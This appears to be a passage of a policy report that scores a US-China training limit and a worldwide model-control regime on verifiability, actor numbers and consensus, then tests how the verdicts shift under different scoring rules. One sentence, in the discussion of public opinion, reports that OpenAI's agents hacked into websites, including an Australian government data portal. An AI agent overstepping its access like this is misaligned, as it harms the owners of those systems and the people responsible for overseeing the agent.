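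Most frontier AI development takes place in the United States and China, so regime A could cover most of the developers that matter now with two governments, about as few parties as an international agreement can have. Each government would work through its own laboratories, cloud companies and chip makers, which have their own secrets to protect.

Monitoring an agreement between the US and China would still need some help from other countries. Chinese companies can rent computing power in data centers abroad. On November 16, 2026, the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on such access, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. A Chinese company could train a model in a third country, so monitors would need records from that country too. Daley also treats his two-party case as a simplification and expects a real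 regime to need other states that host chips and cloud services.

The number of parties needed also depends on how long the limit must last. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused and nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. These are rough guesses about a fast-moving field. If they are right, two parties are enough for regime A to prevent surprises between Washington and Beijing, but not to stop such models from being built anywhere for a decade.

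For regime B, the list includes every government with developers or data centers that could train a dangerous model, every company that holds one, and every person with access to the weights. One thief or defiant publisher could defeat the regime, whereas a single hidden missile changed little under the Cold War missile treaties. Developers have already released the weights of some strong models, including DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which took roughly 4 × 10²⁴ and 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, several times the limit that MIRI proposes for new runs. Regime B could slow the spread of later models but could not recall copies of those already released.

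Control over chip production is the best reason to think that regime B's list could be shorter. Few companies can make advanced AI chips, and a coalition that controlled their output could decide who can train or serve large models. Scher and colleagues expect a coalition led by the United States and China to attract nearly every other state by offering security and access to AI infrastructure, with sanctions for those that refused. Their forecast assumes that the two countries already agree.

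Present controls have far narrower aims, but evasion is still a problem. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that the US government is investigating suspected chip smuggling. It also reports that China has ordered few of Nvidia's H200, the best chip it can buy under license, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent attributes to China's effort to develop its own. Bessent thinks Chinese chip makers are probably many years behind. If they catch up, control over chips would depend on Beijing as much as on Washington.

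### Agreement about danger and agreement about limits

By late November 2026, the American and Chinese governments had agreed that advanced AI carries shared risks, but neither had agreed to limit how it trains or distributes models.

Bessent and China's vice premier, He Lifeng, discussed AI in New York in September. Later that month, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits. The White House said the dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI safety risks together and keep the technology under human control, according to Chinese state media cited in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US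 relations* (2026). The two sides set the next round of the dialogue for November 27, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網.

These steps are useful for regime A because the parties to a limit would need a way to talk. But an incident channel operates after something has gone wrong. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted by AFP in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, gives the example of AI agents that get into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure. With a hotline, one government could assure the other that it had not ordered an attack, without having to disclose what it was training.

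The details of the channel were also unsettled. A Chinese commentary, 华尔街见闻's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, lists questions for the November round: what counts as a major risk, which incidents a government must report and how quickly, and what happens if it doesn't. The writer thinks the two sides can't coordinate later unless they first agree on what a major risk is. By that standard, they are far from agreeing on a training ceiling.

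The only limit on AI that Trump and Xi have agreed on concerns military use. Bessent said on November 20 that they had agreed neither country should launch a major military operation without a human being involved. The pledge did not appear in any written statement after their talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* ("SI," for superintelligence, is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI). Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Harack and colleagues see the poorest prospects for verification in AI-enabled weapons. Verification looks more promising for training runs in data centers, but the leaders have agreed on no limit there. A promise that nobody can check is easy to make, so this one is weak evidence that either side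 would accept a limit that the other could enforce.

Trump's statements make a ceiling look unlikely during his presidency. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, he said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI, according to VOA, though he also called for care and said that it had some bad elements. Mint cites a Fox News report that he had said both he and Xi wanted regulations. The two remarks are compatible if he meant that each country should regulate AI for itself, but then neither supports a joint limit. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future."

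Bessent has also rejected limits because he thinks American laboratories need to keep their lead, which he considers the best defense against dangerous Chinese models. Chan thinks Trump's confidence in that lead makes him more willing to talk. That confidence could also make him less willing to accept a ceiling. Daley argues that a state will welcome mutual warning only if it doesn't expect a small lead to become a lasting monopoly, since a leading state that expected this would gain nothing by revealing its plans.

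A supporter of regime A can answer that opinion may change quickly. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in an essay on November 22 that it was hard to imagine humans keeping control of an AI a thousand times smarter than they are. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, responded by calling for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. OpenAI has admitted that its agents hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. A worse accident might turn opinion against AI development, as the fallout on a Japanese fishing boat turned opinion against nuclear testing. But the test ban took years to negotiate after the fallout, and Wang's essay did not call for a treaty. Scher and colleagues, who strongly favor a halt, say that the political will for one does not yet exist.

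Consensus on regime B may be stronger in one way, because both governments fear that terrorists might use AI to build biological weapons or that hackers might use it to attack infrastructure, so each has reason to keep dangerous models from third parties. It is weaker in another, because they disagree about what the other should have. Washington restricts China's access to chips, and Beijing's foreign and commerce ministries objected to the November rule. A worldwide system would have to settle who may hold the most capable models, and Trump's objection to "globalist regulation" applies to it even more directly than to a bargain between two powers. Giving more countries a voice, as the Chinese commentary on the dialogue proposes, would help a worldwide regime gain support but would also give negotiators more views to reconcile.

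### A range for each condition

The ranges below are this report's reading of the evidence as of late November 2026, and none of the works cited assigns them. The verifiability score is roughly the share of serious violations that other parties would catch in time to respond. For actor numbers, 1 means two governments are enough, and a score near 0 means any of hundreds of independent actors could defeat the regime. For consensus, 1 means the actors who matter accept a limit and its terms, and 0 means they reject any limit.

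| Condition | Regime A: US-China limit on large training runs | Regime B: worldwide control of capable models |
|---|---|---|
| Verifiability | 0.2–0.6 | 0.05–0.25 |
| Actor numbers | 0.6–0.85 | 0.1–0.3 |
| Consensus | 0.1–0.3 | 0.05–0.2 |

**Verifiability.** The low end for regime A assumes a limit that began now and relied on satellites, spies, chip records and declarations. The high end assumes several years of building the hardware that Harack and colleagues describe. It stops at 0.6 because nobody has run such a system at scale, hosts may refuse the access it needs, and some dangerous gains in capability would not show up as large training runs. Regime B scores lower because monitors might notice large-scale use of a forbidden model but would probably miss a copied file or a small private user.

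On actor numbers, Regime A would score close to 1 if its only purpose were to prevent surprises between two governments, but third countries host chips that either side could use, which lowers the score. The score falls toward 0.6 if the limit has to last longer than other developers need to catch up. Regime B gets more than a token score only because few companies make advanced chips.

On consensus, regime A gets some credit for the dialogue, the incident channel and the shared language about human control, though none of these limits training. Its score would rise if either government proposed a ceiling, even if the other rejected it. Regime B gets some credit for the shared fear of terrorists and hackers, but the two powers openly disagree about access to chips, and most other governments would also have to accept the terms.

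The scores for regime A depend on one another. Governments will probably spend years building verification hardware only if they want a limit, so a verifiability of 0.6 is unlikely to occur with a consensus of 0.1. Showing that monitoring can protect secrets might also make governments more willing to agree, which is a reason to start the technical work before they are ready to do so. Scientists did this for two decades by testing ways to detect nuclear explosions, as Daley recalls, and negotiators later built their work into the verification system of the 1996 test-ban treaty.

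## The AI assessment under each scoring rule

To reach a verdict on each AI regime, an analyst has to pick a score within each range, make sure the scores are possible together, and choose a rule for combining them. Regime A, the American and Chinese limit on large training runs, can get its highest verifiability score only after several years of work on monitoring hardware. The table therefore scores it twice, once for a limit that starts now and relies on satellites and chip records, and once for a limit that starts when the hardware is ready. Regime B, worldwide control over who has the most capable models, gets the top of its range on all three conditions. The pass mark is 0.5 and the floor is 0.3, as for the jet-engine powder.

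| | Regime A, starting now | Regime A, after hardware work | Regime B, best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifiability | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| Actor numbers | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Consensus | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Average | 0.37: fails | 0.52: passes | 0.25: fails |
| Geometric mean | 0.30: fails | 0.47: fails | 0.25: fails |
| V-Dem's formula | 0.20: fails | 0.31: fails | 0.13: fails |
| Lowest score | 0.20: fails | 0.25: fails | 0.20: fails |

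The scoring rules lead to different conclusions for only one of the three columns, regime A after the hardware work. Its scores add up to 1.55, for an average of 0.52. Their product is 0.105, whose cube root is 0.47. The lowest score is 0.25, for consensus. The parties could see a good deal of each other's work but have not agreed on a limit, whereas the two makers of the powder agreed on a ban but could not see each other's workshops.

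Regime B fails under every rule because it has no strong condition to make up for the weak ones. An average is higher than the geometric mean or the lowest score only when the scores are uneven.

Regime A also fails under every rule if it starts now. The additive pass therefore applies only to a regime that does not exist yet, and an analyst who reported it as "AI is governable" would omit the years of engineering it depends on.

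### How firm the verdicts are

The average passes narrowly, with the three scores totaling 1.55 against the required 1.5. Lowering the score for actor numbers from 0.70 to 0.64 would reverse the verdict, and that could easily happen while engineers build the monitoring hardware. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At those rates, the fall from 10²⁶ to 10²⁴ operations would take between one and about four years. Each lowering of the ceiling to keep up would bring more developers under the rule, so the 0.6 for verifiability and the 0.7 for actor numbers may never hold at the same time.

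The result under the average also depends on consensus. With the other two scores fixed, regime A passes only if consensus is at least 0.2, the middle of the range for that score. There is evidence for a lower figure. In September, CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* quoted Trump as saying that the United States is "not going to be putting on brakes," two months before he spoke out in Shenzhen against "globalist regulation." If consensus is 0.1, the average falls to 0.47 and regime A fails.

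The weights matter as well. Suppose consensus has weight w and the other two conditions share the rest equally. Their average is 0.65, so the total is

0.65 × (1 − w) + 0.25 × w = 0.65 − 0.4w

This reaches 0.5 only if w is 0.375 or less. Equal weights give consensus 0.333, so an analyst could weight it slightly more than the others and keep the additive verdict, but not at a weight of 0.4.

Next, suppose each of the three scores has an independent error of up to 0.2 in either direction, with all errors in that range equally likely. The table shows how often regime A would pass after the hardware work.

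| Rule | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| Average of at least 0.5 | 59% |
| Geometric mean of at least 0.5 | 34% |
| Lowest score of at least 0.5 | 0% |
| Lowest score of at least 0.3 | 38% |
| Lowest score of at least 0.2 | 63% |

The additive verdict is only slightly more likely to be right than a coin toss. If the errors all went in the same direction, as they might for an analyst who is generally hopeful about governments, its chance of being right would be 54 percent.

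The weakest-link verdict depends heavily on the floor. With a floor of 0.5, regime A fails under any plausible scoring error, because its consensus score can't rise above 0.45. With a floor of 0.2, regime A passes more often than it does under the average. But the other two columns of the first table, where the lowest score is exactly 0.20, also pass at that floor. One of them is a worldwide system with an average score of 0.25, so 0.2 looks too low for a floor on all three conditions, however regime A should be judged.

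These tests favor regime A because they start from a verifiability of 0.6, the top of its range. If each score were equally likely to fall anywhere in its range, the average would reach 0.5 only about 13 percent of the time. The lowest score would practically never reach 0.3, because that is the top of the range for consensus.

### Where more effort would help

Governments can work on the sensors, the diplomacy or both. The table shows how different changes would affect regime A after the hardware work.

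| Change | Average | Geometric mean | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| Verifiability up 0.2 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| Consensus up 0.05 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Consensus up 0.3 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Verifiability up 0.2, consensus down 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.15 |

Raising verifiability to 0.8, which is more than the evidence supports, would bring the geometric mean above the pass mark but leave the lowest score, consensus, unchanged. Raising consensus by only 0.05 would also bring the geometric mean above the pass mark, and would lift consensus to its floor. If consensus rose by 0.3, regime A would pass under every rule in the table, even with a floor of 0.5, but that would take something like both capitals offering a ceiling.

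The last row is based on Daley's worry that better monitors frighten the host. If stronger monitoring lowered regime A's consensus score by 0.1, the average would still rise, while the geometric mean and the lowest score would both fall. An analyst using the average would recommend the sensors and be slow to notice that they had backfired.

The weakest-link rule gives a different kind of poor advice when two scores tie for lowest. If regime A starts now, verifiability and consensus both score 0.2. Raising only one leaves the lowest score at 0.2, so a government that took the rule literally would see no reason to start with either, even though someone has to start.

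### Whether regime A needs all three conditions

The weakest-link rule is right about regime A only if consensus, the condition on which the regime scores lowest, is necessary. The arguments about necessity differ from one condition to the next.

**Verifiability.** Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause in frontier AI between two rival countries and works out how much monitoring would keep them both honest. Each country gets a payoff from each outcome. In Gan's example, a pause that both sides keep is worth 2.5 to each, a race is worth 1.0, and secretly pulling ahead while the other side waits is worth 3.2. If monitors catch a cheat in time, the other country restarts and both are back in the race. With a chance p of being caught, a cheat can expect

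p × 1.0 + (1 − p) × 3.2

Keeping the pause is at least as good as breaking it when p is at least (3.2 − 2.5) ÷ (3.2 − 1.0), or 0.32. This p is nearly the same as the verifiability score, the share of serious violations that others would catch in time. In the example, regime A scores 0.2 if it starts now, which is below the floor, and 0.6 if it starts after the hardware work, which is above it.

With no monitoring, each country does best by racing whatever the other does, so some verifiability is necessary in this model. The minimum depends on what the countries have at stake. Gan's value of 2.5 for a pause assumes that a pause still leaves a 10 percent chance of catastrophe. If it left none, the pause would be worth 2.8 and the minimum would drop to 0.18. If the pause were worth only 1.5, the minimum would be 0.77. A strong shared interest can therefore partly make up for poor monitoring,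 but not for having no monitoring, as long as a country gains more by cheating than by cooperating.

The model also limits monitoring, because neither country will pay more for it than it gains from the pause. At the start of Gan's example, the most monitoring both would pay for catches 49 percent of attempts to cheat. Both sides keep adding chips during the pause, however, so the time a cheater needs to catch up with the leader falls from 12 months to 5.7 over two years, which leaves monitors less time. After month 18.9, the most monitoring the countries would pay for catches less than 32 percent of attempts, and the agreement no longer holds. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend the agreement to month 31.8, and doubling it would rule out an agreement from the first day. In scoring terms, verifiability falls below its floor while the number of parties and their stake in the pause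 stay the same.

Gan acknowledges that no evidence guides the values given to survival and strategic control, and the model leaves out the secrets that monitoring exposes. A mutual race remains a stable outcome even when the conditions for a pause hold, so those conditions are necessary in the model but not sufficient. A 32 percent chance of being caught makes cheating not worth trying, but 68 percent of any attempts would still succeed. Limiting successes to one attempt in ten would require a 90 percent chance of being caught, which in the example takes about three and a half times as much monitoring as either country would pay for.

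Lamberth and Scharre give a reason to set the floor fairly low for this regime. They think restrictions on large-scale computing would work even with some evasion, because a violator needs a great many chips before the violation matters much. Barnett suggests that states that want a limit badly enough could, as a last resort, switch off their AI chips and let a rival's inspectors confirm that the chips had no power. Monitoring would then need hardly any new technology, but the inspected state would lose the use of its existing AI products, which would presumably make it less willing to accept the limit.

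So verifiability is probably necessary for regime A, and the minimum level required rises and falls with the parties' interest in the limit. A fixed minimum doesn't account for this. Neither does a plain average, which would let high enough scores on other criteria make up for having no monitoring.

The case for treating a small number of actors as a necessary condition is weaker. Scher and colleagues write that, to be effective, a halt in AI development "must extend to all countries", but that is a requirement for wide participation, not for few actors at the outset. The Montreal Protocol, which Gan cites, phased out ozone-depleting chemicals with nearly every country taking part. The Chemical Weapons Convention also has many members. Having many parties makes a regime harder to build, but these cases show that it is still possible.

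Strong participating states can also make up for missing ones. Barnett thinks that a few states refusing to cooperate might be manageable through diplomatic or economic pressure, or the threat of force. But one holdout with enough untracked chips to train a dangerous model would undo the regime, however small its share of the world's chips.

A count of actors also leaves out how evenly matched they are. In Gan's example, the follower starts six months behind and needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader, it would need 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Two nearly equal rivals get the same score for actor numbers as two unequal ones, but the nearly equal rivals have more trouble keeping an agreement.

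**Consensus.** A joint limit on training requires both governments to accept it, so consensus is necessary at signing almost by definition. Daley makes the point more broadly: "Verification cannot manufacture a mutual interest in restraint where none exists." Dodge and Hochberg, two critics of AI arms control, want Washington to deny China advanced chips and the tools to make them, which doesn't require Beijing's agreement. That might slow China, but it wouldn't be regime A because it places no limit on American training.

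The opposing argument is that the consensus score of 0.25 describes late 2026, while the regime needs agreement only when it begins, which in the hardware case is years away. Barnett lists 15 developments that could cost governments the ability to restrain AI and grades how far each could be undone. Five are graded almost impossible to reverse, including further progress in algorithms and the release of a dangerous model, and four are graded reversible, including refusal to accept international inspections. If that is right, a low consensus score is a less permanent obstacle than a low verifiability score, and a rule that takes today's lowest score treats them alike.

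Consensus also doesn't require trust. As Barnett notes, the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive monitoring of nuclear sites under the START treaties despite deep distrust. The countries Gan describes cooperate without goodwill because each expects to be better off.

Trump's remarks in September suggest that the American lead may be standing in the way. He put it at a year or more and gave it as a reason not to "open it up." A longer lead should make a limit easier to police, since a cheating follower would need more time to catch up, but it also gives the leader less reason to want a limit. It therefore raises one score and lowers another, and an analyst who scored the conditions separately could easily record only one of these effects.

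On balance, the case for treating a condition as necessary for regime A is strongest for consensus, and AI passes the additive rule only because its other scores make up for its low score on consensus. It is unclear whether 0.25 is a fair forecast of consensus when a limit might begin.

### Compromise rules

An analyst who finds both rules too crude can set a minimum score for one condition and average the scores of any regime that meets it. The British driving test treats serious faults in a similar way. With a minimum of 0.3 on verifiability, regime A passes after the hardware work, since it scores 0.6 on that condition and averages 0.52. It also passes if the minimum applies to actor numbers, but it fails if the minimum applies to consensus. This compromise is less strict than the weakest-link rule, but the analyst must again choose which condition gets the minimum, and that choice determines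 whether regime A passes.

Grouping the conditions as Scharre and Lamberth do gives a similar answer. Verifiability and actor numbers belong to feasibility, where regime A averages 0.65. Consensus stands in for desirability, where regime A scores 0.25. The lower of the two scores counts, and it is below the floor. The powder cleared the same test because its bad score for verifiability was averaged with an excellent one for actor numbers, while regime A's weak score for consensus is the only one under its heading.

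Gan's model suggests a third rule, a minimum verifiability that falls as the shared stake rises. Regime A's verifiability of 0.6 is well above the 0.32 needed when the stake is as large as in Gan's example, but below the 0.77 needed when a pause is worth only 1.5. To use this rule, an analyst would have to convert a consensus of 0.25 into a stake. That is difficult because consensus measures what governments have accepted, and the stake is what they would gain. If both governments would gain a great deal from a limit but haven't recognized it, regime A might need only modest monitoring once they do.

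An analyst who can't decide between the rules can also divide their belief between them. The scores themselves can't be mixed, because 0.52 and 0.25 are not probabilities and don't share a scale. Each view first has to be turned into a chance of success. Suppose that if consensus is necessary, regime A has a 0.1 chance, which allows for the possibility that opinion shifts or that the floor is lower than it looks. If strengths elsewhere can compensate, it has a 0.5 chance. An analyst with 0.6 credence that consensus is necessary gets

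0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.26

These inputs are guesses, but the result can be compared with the cost of trying. If a working limit is worth ten times what it costs to pursue, the attempt is worth making at any chance of success above 0.1, and the dispute over rules hardly matters. If it is worth three times the cost, the chance has to be at least 0.33. The mixture gives a lower chance than that, so the attempt is not worth making unless the analyst's credence that consensus is necessary falls to about 0.42 or lower.

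The same arithmetic can rank projects. Suppose a monitoring project adds 0.2 to verifiability, which raises the chance on the compensating view from 0.5 to 0.6 and leaves it unchanged on the other view. The overall chance rises from 0.26 to 0.30. Suppose a diplomatic project instead adds 0.3 to consensus, which raises the chances to 0.6 on the compensating view and 0.5 on the other. The overall chance rises to 0.54. On these figures, the monitoring project would have to cost about one-seventh as much as the diplomatic one to be equally good value. It might well cost that little, since it needs only a research program, while the diplomatic project needs a change of mind in Washington or Beijing that money can't buy.

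### Which rule published verdicts rely on

Published arguments about whether AI can be limited seldom include scores, but their wording often shows how the writer thinks the conditions combine. Most present the conditions as requirements, whether the writer is hopeful or doubtful.

Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, propose a "pause button" for large training runs that would act through hardware, the tracking of chips, and law. They compare the three to the legs of a tripod and write that "if you remove one, the system is liable to collapse." This comes close to saying that all three are necessary, though "liable to" softens the claim. Within each leg they list several mechanisms, such as chip registries and identity checks on buyers, and they call the system layered and resilient, which suggests that one mechanism could compensate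 if another failed. They don't claim that the political will exists, but they think the design is sound. Their list of conditions is demanding but compatible with optimism, because the conditions are parts that somebody could build.

Barnett is more worried but reasons in much the same way. Barnett says training thresholds "will only be effective if two conditions hold": dangerous models must need large, monitored clusters to train, and anything a developer can train below the threshold must be safe. Restraint will also require "a minimum level of trust" between the major powers, which sets a minimum for something like consensus. The regime fails if governments lose track of existing or new chips, or can't rely on the monitoring. But some of the 15 developments in the paper would only make restraint more costly or intrusive. An analyst who turned the paper into 15 yes-or-no questions and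 failed the regime on any bad answer would wrongly treat those developments as fatal.

The most skeptical verdict comes from Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*. They write that "Proprietary technological models make effective verification impossible," and they treat that as decisive. They also expect China to sign only in order to cheat, and they call the likelihood that any treaty will limit cutting-edge work in autocracies "essentially zero" because so many regimes regard advanced AI as essential. Either obstacle would be enough to rule out a treaty, however well AI did on other conditions. Their wording needs some care as evidence, since they disclose that the AI model Claude largely wrote the middle section of the article, including the claim that visibility is impossible to achieve with AI. The sentence about proprietary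 models comes after that section.

Dodge and Hochberg would score regime A near zero for verifiability and for consensus. With 0.7 for actor numbers, its average would be about 0.23, so changing the scoring rule would not bring them closer to the supporters of a limit. Harack and colleagues disagree with them about the verifiability score, because they think states could learn to check what data centers compute without seeing the models. A demonstration that such checks work against a determined cheat would answer Dodge and Hochberg's objection about verifiability but not their objection about consensus.

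In the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*, Muhammad Amir thinks a conditional pause among the few leading developers would fail because it depends on trust, and "trust is precisely what is missing." That treats trust as necessary for a pause. He is hopeful about two other restraints, human authorization for any use of lethal force and crisis hotlines between major powers. In his view, neither needs trust or verification, because each side gains from them whatever the other does. If he is right, verifiability is not necessary for every kind of AI regime, but his examples are rules about how states use AI in war and offer little evidence about rules on training. The lethal-force rule is also less self-enforcing than he suggests, because a military that expected faster machines to win the opening hour of a war might see a human check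 as a disadvantage.

Two other works consider the conditions in sequence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) asks first whether anyone could check compliance with an international limit, and then whether governments would tolerate the checking. It poses this as a key issue, not as a scoring rule, but the question would be pointless if willing states could manage without verification. Daley reverses the order. He assumes that both sides want warning of each other's training runs, then asks whether monitoring could provide it. His sentence about mutual interest rules out strong verifiability making up for a lack of consensus, but leaves open whether very strong mutual interest could make up for weak monitoring.

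The sentences closest to additive reasoning are about what makes agreement easier. Gan writes that rivals cooperate more easily when they have a lot at stake together and there are only a few of them, which treats both as matters of degree. In the formal part of the same paper, each country must pass both a deterrence test and a participation test, and one country's surplus can't cover the other's shortfall. Lamberth and Scharre also use both additive and necessary-condition wording, as in their earlier statements about desirability and verification. When they combine the two, they seem to favor necessity, though cautiously. They write that an agreement with clear terms and the support of the states that matter "could falter if states lack the means to verify others' compliance."

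None of these writers adds up scores for AI and concludes that the total is high enough, so nobody in this group has defended the additive pass for regime A, even though a checklist can produce it. This may be partly because most of them are judging a particular proposal, which leads them to look for the part that would make it fail. An analyst ranking 14 technologies for a ministry, as Tucker did, has no design to test and more reason to average the scores.
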